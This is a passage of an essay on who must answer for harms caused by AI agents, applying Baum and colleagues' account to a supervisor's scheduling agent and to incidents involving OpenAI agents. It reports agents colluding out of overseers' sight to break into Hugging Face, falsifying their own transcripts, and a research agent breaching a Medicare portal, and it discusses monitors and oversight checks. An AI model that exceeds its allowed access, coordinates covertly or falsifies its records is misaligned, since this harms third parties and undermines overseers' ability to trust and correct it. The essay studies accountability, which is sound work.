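Even with a record that meets all three requirements, an inspector can learn less than the caseworker could with the query tool. She could rerun the man's claim with a new postcode, but an inspector can't rerun the week with a different email, because the journalist would have replied differently and every later step would have changed. The inspector can replay a single request, or simulate the correspondents and hope the simulations behave like the real ones.

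### Who may demand an answer

A student may suspect that the agent has been turning her away. Readable records don't help her if only her supervisor is entitled to read them. Baum and colleagues therefore add *standing*, a recognised right to demand an answer. They follow Kiener in using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's idea of a *power*. Someone with standing has a power because her asking obliges the other person to respond. A curious stranger could ask the same question without creating that obligation.

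The student has standing because supervising her is part of the principal's role. The principal can't remove that standing by leaving students out of the agenda. The student also keeps it if nobody can reconstruct why the agent refused her, since she is asking her supervisor for an answer rather than a record of the agent's reasoning.

The supervisor might *justify* the refusals by showing that deadlines had to come first that week. She might offer an *excuse*, admitting that the agenda should have separated supervision from routine requests but arguing that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. She might say that her role didn't require her to prevent the harm, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she should acknowledge the wrong and apologise.

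Baum and colleagues concede that standing is little use without the resources to exercise it. A student who needs a reference from her supervisor may not dare to complain. The log also contains other people's correspondence, so it would be wrong to give her all of it. The university could instead let an ombudsman read the log and tell her how the agent treated students. The EU's Court of Justice chose a similar arrangement for trade secrets.

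### Who was at fault?

How the supervisor should answer depends on what went wrong, and Baum and colleagues distinguish several cases. In the first, she writes a reasonable agenda and inspects the records conscientiously, and harm still follows. She is not to blame, but she is strictly answerable, like Kiener's lorry driver.

In the second case the principal was careless. She may have left out something that her role plainly required, or never read the records. An omission that is excusable at first can become careless later. In the first week she might not have known that students ask late. By the tenth week she either knew from the records or would have known if she had read them.

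In the third case, she did her part but the system failed. Perhaps it had no way to represent her priorities, or it represented them but acted against them. The provider has to answer for this failure, because it designed the parts that were meant to make the agent follow the agenda.

The second case will often be hard to tell from the third. The supervisor will say that she told the agent to put students first, and the provider will say that her instructions were vague. Someone has to check what the agenda said on the day, then test whether the agent behaves differently when the wording is clearer. If the provider holds the old versions and only it can run the test, it controls the evidence about its own fault, much as Fujitsu did with the Horizon error records.

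Baum and colleagues follow Kiener in holding that the provider and the principal may each have to answer for the whole harm, so the provider's failure doesn't necessarily release the principal from responsibility.

### Reading what the agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

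Unlike the secretary agent's refusals, these agents' actions weren't individually defensible, since agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But no single record explained the attack. The researchers sampled 30 trajectories and found that 9 of the agents had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. To see this, they had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

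The records fell far short of the requirement that a human be able to manage them. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long. If they averaged only a million, one person reading full time would need more than thirty years. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found these agents often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another didn't make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

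The records were not entirely trustworthy, as roughly 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and some looked for ways to falsify them. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments with falsification but could not rule out better-hidden ones. An agent that expects an inspection can prepare for it, as the carmakers did for the emissions test.

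The researchers also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could read what the model had done and not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances. By Hauer and colleagues' standard, they could pass judgment but had only a limited ability to ask questions.

METR agreed the scope of its review with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did but very little about whether anyone at OpenAI had been careless.

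In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress called it imperative to understand the incident, including any negligence by OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed an investigation that would have gone further than the August review, examining whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months.

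### Eighty-three days to an email

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found that an agent it had asked to research medical spending had broken into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent read some non-public data, but OpenAI says it saw no personal records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

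For those 83 days Services Australia was entitled to an answer but didn't know there was anything to ask about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. People can't use their standing to demand an answer if they don't know that an agent has affected them. If the principal or the provider holds the only record, that party has to tell them, but Baum and colleagues' three requirements for records don't mention this duty.

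Their cycle doesn't obviously include it either. They claim that a principal who properly writes, monitors and revises her agenda has done everything her role requires to guard against harm. But revising the agenda to protect next month's students doesn't help the one who missed her supervision. A principal who finds that pattern should contact the student, just as OpenAI should have contacted Services Australia in August.

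The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts first and because its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. Wanting more facts might excuse a few days but hardly four weeks. Treating the breach as a technical matter helps to explain why the message went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it until the following day. The government added its own delay, since the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

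The breach and the delay raise different questions of fault. Whether OpenAI was careless about the breach depends on what it had done to keep the agent away from other people's systems, and on how foreseeable such behaviour was. Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which counts against the company but does not prove carelessness. Fault for the delay is much easier to judge, because by 12 August people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have written to Services Australia that day.

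Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they act, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The alarm works like one of Baum and colleagues' escalation triggers. Nobody has to approve each step, and if the alarm works, somebody reads the trajectory the same day instead of two months later.

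OpenAI still has to read about 50 petabytes of old records. Chris Lehane, another executive, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that AI flags material for humans to examine. This is probably the only feasible method, but it has the weakness that METR found, because people will seldom see what the AI fails to flag. Lehane also said that OpenAI contacts those affected once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he promised no deadline. Nine days earlier, Kwon had told the Australians that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Because a company decides for itself how confident it must be, it could keep both promises or neither.

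A legal deadline would remove that discretion. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government announced plans for an AI regulator and significant penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's account, adds that the government accepted a recommendation to require companies to report harm within a set time, and would consider a new offence of failing to prevent it. It also reports that police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't establish that no crime occurred.

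### Does the responsibility gap close?

Baum and colleagues claim that their account closes the responsibility gap for answerability. Whenever an agent causes a harm that the principal's role required her to guard against, somebody owes an explanation. This is convincing in the case of the supervisor and her students. She chose to use the agent, wrote its agenda and could have read its records, so it doesn't matter that she knew nothing about Wednesday's refusal.

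Like Kiener's argument, the account doesn't change who is to blame, and it doesn't settle who should pay compensation. It therefore doesn't narrow the gap for anyone who defines the gap as a shortage of people to blame. This is a weak objection, because blaming somebody would be unfair if everyone took proper care.

A more serious problem is that the account covers few cases. Baum and colleagues limit it to a single human principal, excluding agents that negotiate with one another, principals who share oversight, and institutional principals. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of cooperating agents, and in both incidents the principal was a company. The account would also exclude the benefits agency if it replaced its fraud model with an agent.

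Kiener's view of shared answerability could be extended to companies, but an outsider would have trouble using it. One employee may have written the agent's instructions, another run the test and a third read the logs, and Services Australia couldn't have known whom to ask. The parliamentary committee questioned the organisation, as Bovens says forums often do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, so Kwon answered for work that other people had done. This can be a good answer if the person giving it has access to the records and the authority to promise changes. It would help to name such a person for the agents an organisation runs before anything goes wrong.

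Baum and colleagues also worry that oversight could be just for show. A university could keep a well-written agenda and a signed inspection sheet for every week while nobody learned anything from the records. They say their requirements make such a pretence easier to recognise but don't prevent it. One way to catch it would be to plant a run of refused student requests in a copy of the log and see whether the inspector notices. Another is to check the agenda's past versions, since an agenda that hasn't changed after a year of inspections suggests either an unusually good first draft or a lack of attention.

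They think the evidence on agents already in use suggests that current systems don't meet their requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet have it, organisations should wait before using them. An organisation that went ahead anyway could not excuse itself by saying that nobody could read the records, because it would have known that when it started. The conclusion doesn't extend to every agent. The head of a research group can reasonably let software with imperfect records manage her calendar, as long as she spends a few minutes each Friday counting the people it turned away.
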